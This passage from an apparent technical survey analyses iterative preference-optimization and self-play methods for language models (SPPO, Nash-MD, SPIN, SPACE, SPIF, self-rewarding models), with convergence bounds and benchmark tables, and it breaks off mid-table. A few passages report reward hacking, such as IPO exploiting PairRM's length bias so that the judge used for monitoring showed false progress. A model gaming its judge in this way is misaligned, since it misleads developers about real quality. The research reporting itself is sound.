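Training stops before the model gets far toward these targets. Each round makes one pass over 20,000 prompts, or about 310 gradient steps. If a log-ratio has moved by 5 nats and its target is 400, the push on that response is still 99% of what it was at the start. The loss therefore acts almost like ordinary policy gradient, with the win rate against the round's starting model as the reward. Wu and colleagues point out this connection, and it probably describes the run better than the equilibrium theorem does.

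### SPPO's experiment

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them in pairs, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became training data. PairRM takes two responses as input, so its preferences can form cycles.

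They trained iterative DPO and iterative IPO in the same setting. For all three methods, they chose hyperparameters by win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

| Method | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
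|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Length-controlled win rate | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| | Uncorrected win rate | 14.7% | 23.5% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| | Average length in characters | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| | GSM8K school mathematics | 41.9% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 42.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Length-controlled win rate | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| | Uncorrected win rate | 14.7% | 20.4% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
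| | Average length in characters | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| | GSM8K school mathematics | 41.9% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Iterative IPO | Length-controlled win rate | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| | Uncorrected win rate | 14.7% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 22.5% |
| | Average length in characters | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| | GSM8K school mathematics | 41.9% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 37.5% |

SPPO improved in every round on AlpacaEval 2, while on the length-controlled measure DPO declined after the second round and IPO after the first. DPO lost almost ten points on mathematics, nearly all of them in the third round. SPPO kept its mathematics score, but its average over six standard benchmarks also peaked in the second round.

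When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare the trained models, however, each round beat the one before for all three methods. The third IPO model even beat the third SPPO model. They attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias toward long responses, which fits the 65% increase in IPO's response length. A developer who monitored training with PairRM, which also supplied the labels, would therefore have seen steady progress in the two methods that were getting worse.

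The DPO baseline may be weaker than necessary. The company Snorkel had already trained the same starting model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using the same prompts and PairRM. That model scored 26.4% on the length-controlled measure, two points behind SPPO rather than six. However, it wrote much longer responses, averaging 2,736 characters, and scored only 36.8% on GSM8K.

Best-of-n sampling achieved much of the first round's gain without further training, though it requires multiple samples per answer. Drawing 16 responses from the starting model and keeping the one PairRM ranked highest gave 22.5%, against 24.8% after one round of SPPO.

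SPPO also improved a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 22.9% to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8% over three rounds, while the model's GSM8K score fell by one point in total. On Mistral, estimating win rates from two responses rather than five gave almost the same result after round three, 28.3% instead of 28.5%. The theory relies on precise win rates against the whole policy, but that precision seems to matter little in a run this short.

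For three rounds, the theorem covers the average policy, an equal mixture of the starting model and the models after rounds one and two. Uncorrected win rates against a fixed opponent average linearly, so this mixture would win about 22% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The model that Wu and colleagues kept won 31%. Averaging helps when a policy cycles, but here each round's model beat the previous one, so averaging would only have mixed in older, worse models.

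These results show that the method improved the model, but not how close it came to an equilibrium. Nobody trained a challenger to beat the final model, so the results don't measure the duality gap.

An overconfident judge can also make later rounds worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often assigns a near-certain win to one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO then trains the model strongly on a difference that hardly exists. Their method moves the target win rate toward 50% in proportion to how similar the responses are, and adds a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart.

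The adjustment treats both responses equally, so their win rates still add up to one and the O(1/√T) rate for the average policy still holds. But the rate now applies to the game with adjusted preferences, which has its own equilibrium. A Llama-3-8B model trained this way reached 47.5% on the length-controlled measure.

### Guarantees for the policy one keeps

Using the average policy requires storing the model from every round. A developer could instead train one network to imitate samples from all these models, which adds an imitation error.

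A more general device is the average-to-last-iterate reduction. The win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its members, so with π̄_t for the average of the first t policies,

P(y ≻ π_t) = t · P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) · P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1})

A run can therefore take the average as its current policy and use subtraction to recover the win rates for the next update. But the subtraction multiplies any error in the measured win rates by about t, so this method works better for games where win rates can be computed exactly than for language models with noisy judges.

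Munos and colleagues change the game instead. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds the usual KL penalty with weight β for both players, which gives the game a unique equilibrium π\*. Each round first mixes the current policy with the reference, by a weighted average of their log-probabilities. It then applies the multiplicative-weights update to this mixture, using win rates against the mixture. The pull toward the reference stops the circling, and the last policy satisfies

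KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1))

At β = 0.1, the bound after three rounds is 200 nats. The reference policy is at most 1/(2β) = 5 nats from the equilibrium, because otherwise either player would gain by switching back to the reference policy. The bound takes about 160 rounds to fall to 5 nats, and until then it guarantees nothing better than no training would.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium. Against a challenger D nats from the reference, the new equilibrium can have a gap of up to 2βD in the original game. With D = 5 and β = 0.1, this bound is 1, which is too large to be informative. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the bound to 0.1, but the theorem then guarantees an improvement over the reference only after about 1,600 rounds.

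Other methods vary the update or the way a network approximates it. INPO keeps the KL penalty but plays against the current policy rather than a mixture, and it replaces estimated win rates with a squared loss on pairs. MPO also has a guarantee for the last policy, but each round requires a full inner optimization. EGPO uses an extragradient step, which makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then makes the real update from the original point. When the policies are cycling, this bases the real update on where the opponent is heading.

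The optimistic multiplicative-weights update (OMWU) needs half as many measurements because it reuses the win rates from the previous trial policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that OMWU's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty. The paper also compares how many updates each method needs to reduce the gap to δ.

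| Method | Order of updates needed | At δ = 0.1 with constants set to one | Policy covered | One gradient step per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/δ² | 100 | average | yes |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | 100 | average | no |
| MPO | 1/δ² | 100 | last | no |
| ONPO | 1/δ | 10 | average | no |
| EGPO | 1/δ | 10 | last | yes |
| OMWU | ln(1/δ) | 2 | last | yes |

The third column overstates how well OMWU suits a short run, because the constants are far from one. OMWU converges fast only after a burn-in period. The bound on the burn-in grows as D₀³A²/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, A is the number of responses and D₀ is the initial KL distance from the equilibrium. The bound also depends on η and the preferences.

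Suppose training on the extreme cycle, again with η = 0.5, starts from a policy that gives one response 91% of the probability. Ignoring its hidden constant, the formula allows a burn-in of about 28,000 rounds. With 100 equally likely responses and the same initial distance, it allows at least 800 trillion rounds.

The optimistic update actually converges much faster than that, and Chen and colleagues say they don't expect either of their bounds to be tight. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, the optimistic update reduces the distance to equilibrium by about 1% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes around 214 rounds. The plain update increases the distance by about 1% per round. After three rounds, though, the two updates would differ by only a few percent in this example.

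The theorem also assumes that every response appears in some equilibrium. A string of random characters that loses to every sensible answer appears in none, so the assumption fails for a real language model. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, without a condition of this kind, a broad class of algorithms, including OMWU, can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on random games with 10 responses, where each response had its own adjustable number, and on games with 100 responses and a small neural network. OMWU converged at the predicted linear rate in all the smaller games and did best in the larger ones, with some noise. The methods with a KL penalty levelled off at a gap that depended on β. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge with 10 inner gradient steps per round, although they already took 3 to 10 times as long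 to run. The team did not have the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

Some theorems promise only that one of the rounds produced a good policy. Zhang and colleagues prove such a best-iterate guarantee for PROSPER, their method for judges that score several criteria. A policy's value in their game is its win rate on its worst criterion against an adversarial opponent, plus a penalty that keeps the opponent near the reference policy. After T rounds, the best of the policies falls short of the optimum by at most

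O(√(1/T) + √(Cε))

Here ε is the error in fitting each update and C is the coverage ratio of the reference policy. With the constant set to one, the first term alone is 0.58 after three rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. C can be extremely large for long responses. Finding the good round is also harder than in iterative DPO, because the developer would have to test each policy against every possible opponent.

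### Exploration

Most of these rates assume that the algorithm knows the win rates of all responses. A real run learns only about the responses it samples. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can miss important responses for a very long time, much as online DPO can. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy from the first T rounds keeps a gap above some constant, as long as

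4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. For three rounds of 20,000 samples, this means that INPO fails with 95% probability at any β below about 0.016. At β = 0.0025, the value in their main INPO run, it would keep failing for more than 10³⁶ rounds. As with online DPO, this is a worst case.

Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, adds a separate explorer policy and an extra loss term to the update. The explorer searches for responses about which the current policy is most uncertain, given the data collected so far. The loss term rewards the current policy for keeping its own recent responses likely. This is almost the reverse of XPO's exploration bonus, which makes the reference policy's responses less likely. In a game, the opponent changes along with the policy, so Nan and colleagues use the loss term to stabilize the policy and rely on the explorer for exploration.

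ENPO's regret bound avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β but is still far from practical. With β = 0.1 and the problem's complexity at its minimum, the bound on average regret falls to 1 only after trillions of rounds. The number of samples per round also grows during training.

For language models, Nan and colleagues used a simpler version called DENPO, which replaces the explorer's optimization with a DPO-style loss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled and use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user requests.

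| η | β | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard. INPO greatly improved the model at the smallest step size, a setting where the worst-case theorem allows complete failure. At the largest step size, INPO made the model worse than before training in all three runs. DENPO remained stable throughout.

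These results support the stabilizing term more clearly than the exploration. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by only two points on AlpacaEval 2 and four on Arena-Hard. The results don't isolate the effect of the step size, because β also falls in the last two rows of the table. They don't isolate the explorer's contribution either.

### Whether better rates gave better models

Chen and colleagues' study reports no language-model results for OMWU, the method with the best rate, and the scores of the methods that have been tested don't follow the order of their guarantees. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, XPO scored 40.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and INPO scored 45.8% at its default setting. XPO has a regret bound without exponential dependence on 1/β, though only under the Bradley–Terry model, while INPO provably has no such bound in the worst case.

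That experiment also had no preference cycles. The training preferences came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so A, B and C always have a consistent order. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives the highest-scoring response. INPO's advantage over XPO must therefore come from something other than its ability to represent cyclic preferences, such as the loss, the step size or the choice of training pairs.

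Munos and colleagues compared several training opponents on a summarization task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Nash-MD did best when the opponent was mostly the current policy, mixed with a small share of the starting model. This version beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and an RLHF baseline in 60%. Pure self-play performed about as well as RLHF, and a policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat RLHF 15% of the time.

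Munos and colleagues also tested a variant whose opponent uses a moving average of past weights. At one averaging rate, the averaged model beat the last model in 66% of comparisons, and at a faster rate it won 48%. They did not tune each method separately, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking. The experiment also used policy-gradient approximations instead of the exact updates their theorem assumes.

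The ablation in *Back to Blackwell* comes closer to testing whether the game itself helps. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full method and with a version that always played against the fixed reference policy. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the starting model scored 25.3%, the fixed-opponent version 33.6%, and the full method 37.6%. On style-controlled Arena-Hard, they scored 44.2%, 45.5% and 46.1%, respectively. The adversarial opponent added four points on the first test and less than one on the second. A third version, in which the judge gave one overall verdict instead of scoring each criterion, scored 38.2% on AlpacaEval, slightly above the full method, but 42.0% on Arena-Hard, below the starting model.

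## Self-play against human demonstrations

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs only demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate, whereas the game in the previous section needs a judge to compare responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* for models that have already had supervised fine-tuning on those demonstrations.

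In each round, the current model π_k generates an answer y′ to every prompt x. The developer then trains the next model with the DPO loss, using the demonstration y as the chosen response, y′ as the rejected one and π_k as the reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model learns to distinguish demonstrations from the old model's answers, while the old model's objective is to generate answers indistinguishable from demonstrations.

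The paper calls the demonstrations human, but its experiments use UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models wrote. Most of the experiments below use the same data.

### Where training should stop

Chen and colleagues prove that if the model already matches the distribution of the demonstrations, π_data, no other policy has a lower expected loss, so training stops. If the model doesn't match π_data, some policy has a lower loss for a suitable β. With the logistic loss, which SPIN shares with DPO, any β up to 1 is suitable. The theorem assumes the model class contains π_data.

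Training stops when demonstrations and model answers come from the same distribution, because each pair is then equally likely to appear in either order. Giving one answer a margin of 2 over the other lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 if that answer is the demonstration, but raises it to 2.13 if the other answer is.

The stopping point exists only with unlimited samples. A real dataset usually has one demonstration per prompt, so the reversed pair never appears and the loss can keep falling after the model matches π_data, as it can in DPO with single labels.

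If each round reaches its exact optimum, the next policy is

π_{k+1}(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) [π_data(y|x) / π_k(y|x)]^(1/β)

The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly describes SPIN as a way to recover a policy at the level of the demonstrations. But supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum, because maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations minimizes KL(π_data ‖ π). SPIN could therefore outperform it only when data or training is limited, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

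### Contraction above β = 1, overshoot below

Li and colleagues prove that the exact update brings the model closer to the data in every round if β is at least 1. Write a = 1/β. The normalized update is π_k^(1−a) π_data^a / Z, and substituting it into the KL divergence gives

KL(π_data ‖ π_{k+1}) = (1 − a) KL(π_data ‖ π_k) + ln Z

Here Z is the average of (π_data/π_k)^a under π_k. For a ≤ 1 this power is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives Z ≤ 1 and ln Z ≤ 0. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/β of the divergence. At β = 2, at most 12.5% remains after three rounds.

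This bound is fairly loose when the model is close to the data. The exact update multiplies the gap in log-odds between model and data by 1 − 1/β, and for small gaps the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. At β = 2, each round therefore leaves about a quarter of the divergence, rather than the half allowed by the bound.

The same multiplier also describes training below β = 1, where the lemma no longer applies. When β is between 0.5 and 1, the policy overshoots but still converges. At 0.5 it swings back and forth forever, and below 0.5 each swing is larger than the last. In the table, the model initially chooses A half the time and A appears in 60% of the demonstrations, so the initial KL divergence is 0.02 nats.

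| β | Chance of A after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | KL from the data after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 55.1% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 50% | 69.2% | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | practically 0% | practically 100% | 118 |

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every round except the last. At that value, one exact round raises the divergence in this example from 0.02 to 0.97 nats.

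A round that stops early can still move the model toward the data. Suppose training covers a fraction f of the distance, in log-odds, from π_k to the round's optimum. Training then multiplies the gap to the data by 1 − f/β. At β = 0.1, covering 5% of the distance halves the gap and covering 10% closes it. Beyond 20%, the model ends farther from the data than it started. A network won't move all its log-odds in proportion, so these percentages are only a guide.

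### SPIN's four rounds

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. They sampled 50,000 prompts and ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. With two passes over the pairs and batches of 64, the whole run took about 11,000 gradient steps.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
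|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| β | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Peak learning rate | – | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

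SPIN raised the average by five points, and more than half of the gain came in the first round. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat instead lowered the average to 57.23. A version of the starting model trained with DPO on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 scored 61.31, and SPIN passed that score in its second round.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model is approaching a limiting point. However, they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value before round three and multiplied β by 50 before round four, because they already believed the model was close to convergence. At β = 5, a margin of 5 requires a change of only 1 nat in the relative log-probability of the two answers, compared with 50 nats at β = 0.1. With these settings, the last round would probably have changed any model very little.

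*FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write spreadsheet formulas, using the same values of β and cutting the learning rate in the last of four rounds. The share of formulas that exactly matched the reference rose by 1.9 points in the first round and by 6.7 points overall. Xie interprets the flattening of these gains as the convergence the theory predicts, but the change of settings makes this evidence weak too.

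Xie also argues that plain SPIN fails on this task because a formula can have several correct forms. SUM(A1:A5) might be the demonstration for one prompt and the rejected answer for another, where the demonstration is A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Xie's method runs both formulas and gives a pair at most a quarter of the usual weight if the results agree. A policy that matched the data would use each form as often as the demonstrations do. But if the demonstrations use one form 60% of the time, an exact round at β = 0.1 would make the model use it almost exclusively.

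### Whether stopping early explains the gains

A developer can check whether a round moved the model toward the data without knowing π_data. The average of ln [π(y|x) / π_k(y|x)] over demonstrations equals

KL(π_data ‖ π_k) − KL(π_data ‖ π)

so it is positive if the model came closer and negative if it moved away.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked this log-ratio on the training data during SPIN's first round and found that it fell. The margin between the demonstrations and the model's own answers still grew, because the latter lost probability faster. The divergence that should shrink according to the contraction lemma therefore grew on the training demonstrations. SPIN still tends to raise benchmark scores in its early rounds, so convergence to the data is a poor explanation for those gains.

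Stopping early probably still matters, because exact updates at β = 0.1 would soon have concentrated almost all the model's probability on a few answers, and that did not happen. But the round evidently did not stop early enough to bring the model closer to the data.

Overshoot is one possible reason. Another is the squeezing effect seen in DPO, where lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Measuring the log-probability of held-out demonstrations every few dozen steps would help distinguish the two. If overshoot is the cause, this log-probability should rise at first and fall later, whereas squeezing could make it fall from the start.

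Varying the length of training rounds at β = 0.1 and β = 1 would test the role of early stopping more directly. If SPIN works because its rounds stop before reaching the exact update, longer rounds should eventually make the model worse at β = 0.1. They should do less harm at β = 1, because the exact update there matches the data distribution.

Chen and colleagues trained for more epochs in the first round. Most of the gain in scores came in the first two epochs, and scores then stayed roughly level, without the decline one would expect from overshoot. But if the gradients had almost vanished by then, the extra epochs would have changed little anyway.

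### Repairs to the loss

Several groups have tried to make SPIN more stable. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) reports that performance improved with a KL penalty toward the base model and with opponents that mix several past policies. Both changes should reduce the swings that a small β causes, although the penalty also moves the fixed point away from the data.

SPACE changes the loss so that demonstrations and model answers no longer enter only through their difference. With ρ for the log-ratio ln [π/π_k] and equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the loss is

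ln(1 + exp(−ρ(y))) + ln(1 + exp(ρ(y′)))

The first term rewards the model for making the demonstration more likely than before, even if its own answer has already become less likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimizer is π_data and that a model stays there once it reaches it. One exact round would therefore be enough to reach π_data, as with SPIN at β = 1.

They motivate the change by arguing that SPIN's loss becomes constant once the model's answers resemble the demonstrations, making any policy optimal. This is true when the two answers in a pair are identical, but not when only their distributions match, because the symmetry argument above then gives the logistic loss a unique minimum. Their formula for SPIN subtracts one loss from another, and the result does become constant on average when the distributions match, but Chen and colleagues apply a single loss to the difference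 between the two answers' log-ratios.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fix, T-SPIN, which drops the reference policy from the loss. It also adds a term, weighted 0.1 after the first round, that rewards the model for preferring its recent answers to the starting model's. The aim is to keep the training signal useful when recent answers are hard to tell from demonstrations.

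However, T-SPIN lacks SPIN's fixed point, so an exact update can move a model away from the demonstrations even after it has matched them. Suppose A makes up 60% of the demonstrations and 60% of the current model's outputs, but 50% of the starting model's. With the default settings, an exact round of T-SPIN would move the current model back to 50.9%. If T-SPIN works better than SPIN, the reason can't be that its exact updates reach the data distribution more reliably.

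Both papers compare their method with SPIN over five rounds, using 50,000 UltraChat prompts. Each reports an average over ten tests, but the two sets of tests differ, so only scores from the same experiment are comparable.

| Experiment | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
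| | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

SPIN improved Zephyr by at most 2.6 points and hardly helped Mistral. In the T-SPIN experiments, supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 UltraChat examples scored 42.01 on Zephyr and 44.17 on Mistral, higher than any SPIN round. T-SPIN exceeded both scores with a quarter of the demonstrations. Largely the same group wrote both papers and tested SPIN against its own methods, so it may not have tuned the SPIN runs as well as it could have.

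T-SPIN's historical term seems to account for much of its advantage. Without it, the Zephyr average was 41.79 after five rounds instead of 43.47, and the score dipped in the second round.

SPACE's scores rise steadily from round to round, which is hard to reconcile with its theorem, because an exact first round would have left no room for later improvement. With more training on the first round's pairs, scores levelled off below those of the second round. Drawing three model answers per prompt raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but the advantage had disappeared by the third round. More rounds may therefore be needed partly because each round uses a limited number of samples.

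### Small gains over supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested SPIN, SPACE and their own method, SPIF, on two Qwen3 models and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. They again used 50,000 UltraChat examples and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows scores averaged across four tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | SPACE, round 3 | SPIF, round 3 |
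|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.0 / 64.4 / 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.2 / 64.4 / 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.0 / 73.4 / 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

After three rounds, SPIN was within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, while SPIF led it by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The differences were somewhat larger on GSM8K, where SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral, and SPIF beat it by 2.9 and 3.5.

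SPIF replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. It pushes β ln [π/π_k] toward 0.5 on demonstrations and toward −0.5 on the model's own answers, so the reward always has a finite target. Li and colleagues bound the duality gap of this kind of training by a term that shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds and grows with the square of the largest reward. Like most of the equilibrium theorems, this bound applies only to the average policy.

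A finite reward can still correspond to an enormous change in the policy. At Li and colleagues' setting of β = 0.001, a reward of 0.5 means raising a demonstration's log-probability by 500 nats, which is impossible for an answer that starts at −100 because log-probabilities cannot exceed 0. A second penalty, on the squared log-ratio, lowers the target to about 1 nat with the published settings. When they removed this penalty on Qwen3-4B, the average score after three rounds fell only from 66.7 to 66.0. A model near the 500-nat target would hardly have scored so similarly, so training without the penalty must have stopped far from its optimum.

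### Two readings of the plateau

Li and colleagues also ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score rose for three rounds and then levelled off. They take this as support for the view that self-play on demonstrations is imitation and can't improve a model beyond what it imitates. On that reading, the plateau is the fixed point from the theorem. A plateau could also mean that the optimizer has stalled while the model still differs from the data.

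The size of SPIN's gradients suggests that training stalled rather than reaching the fixed point. Li and colleagues found that SPIN's gradient norm started near 10⁴ and quickly fell to around 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. The gradient should also average out to zero at the fixed point, but only over very many pairs. On a batch of 64 pairs, random differences between answers would still leave a norm of roughly an eighth of that for a single pair, so reaching the fixed point could not explain a fall by a factor of 100 million.

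Saturation of the logistic loss could nearly halt training, whether or not the model resembles the data. As in DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, and at a margin of about 19 it is roughly 10^8 times smaller than at a margin of zero. At β = 0.1, reaching that margin means the model has changed the relative log-probability of the two answers by about 190 nats.

Chen and colleagues used the RMSProp optimizer, which, like Adam, divides its steps by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so steps can grow again even if gradients stay small. But after a sudden fall of this size, the average would take about 3,700 steps to adjust at the usual setting, which is longer than one of SPIN's rounds.

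A new round resets the margins to zero and supplies new answers, so training can make progress again. This fits the results of both the SPIN and SPACE experiments, where a new round helped more than extra epochs on old pairs. If the first round had reached the fixed point, a second would not have improved the model.

The comparison between SPIN and SPACE is also evidence against the fixed-point reading. Both methods target π_data and started from the same Mistral model with the same kind of data. SPIN peaked at 49.33 in its third round, while SPACE reached 52.43. Two models that matched π_data would get the same scores, so at least one of these did not match it. SPIN's falling log-probabilities on the demonstrations suggest that SPIN was the one that fell short.

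SPIF's six-round plateau is harder to explain as a stall, because its gradients stayed large, at least in the training Li and colleagues plotted. But four benchmark scores don't measure how close the model's responses are to UltraChat's. The model might have matched the demonstrations, or it might have learned everything in them that helps on those tests while still writing quite differently.

A separate classifier could help settle the question for either method. A developer would train it to distinguish demonstrations from the final model's answers, then test it on prompts that neither the classifier nor the model had seen. At the fixed point, no classifier can be right more than half the time. If one is right much more often, the model has not reached the data distribution, and something else must explain the plateau.

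## Models that judge and train themselves

In a self-rewarding loop, the model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, whereas SPIN learns from demonstrations and the preference games need a separate judge. In some self-rewarding loops, the model also writes its own questions. The theorems about these loops describe a model becoming more likely to give answers it already favours. The longest runs improved for four to nine rounds and then got worse.

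### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B to act as its own judge. The first round was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. An earlier model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

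1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO at β = 0.1, unless their scores are equal.

The second round used 3,964 pairs and the third used 6,942. With batches of 16, one pass takes about 250 gradient steps in the second round and 430 in the third.

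| | Round 1, human data | Round 2, self-judged | Round 3, self-judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long. The win rates are not corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers, so it is unclear how much the answers improved. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, though people can favour longer answers too.

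The model did become a slightly better judge. Two rounds of training on its own judgments raised its agreement with human rankings by 3 points, compared with 13.6 points from the grading examples in the first round. The process also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints every 200 steps to help decide when to stop training.

The first self-judged round added 5.4 points to the win rate and the second added 5.1. Yuan and colleagues expect such gains to level off eventually, but this run ended too early to show where.

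Later methods address some of these weaknesses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and trains on the result. Its developers argue that reward hacking is more likely when the judge stops improving, and they also correct for response length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at mathematics.

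### Sharpening

A model that grades itself receives no new facts, so it is not obvious why it should improve at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model can often recognize a good answer that it seldom writes. They use the term sharpening for any training that moves probability toward answers the model itself rates highly. Their theorems use the simplest possible rating, the starting model's own log-probability:

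r_self(y|x) = ln π_base(y|x)

Let y\*(x) be the starting model's most likely answer to prompt x. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

π̂(y\*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ for at least a share 1 − ε of prompts

A perfectly sharpened model is defined as one that always gives the starting model's most likely answer, correct or not, so the starting model determines the limit.

With this rating as the reward, the KL-regularized optimum is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If the next round uses the new model as both judge and reference, the power grows by the same factor again, but the ranking of answers stays the same. At β = 1, the power doubles each round, to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

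These exact updates can first raise accuracy and then lower it. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the starting model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Round | Right on easier half | Right on harder half | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 99.6% |
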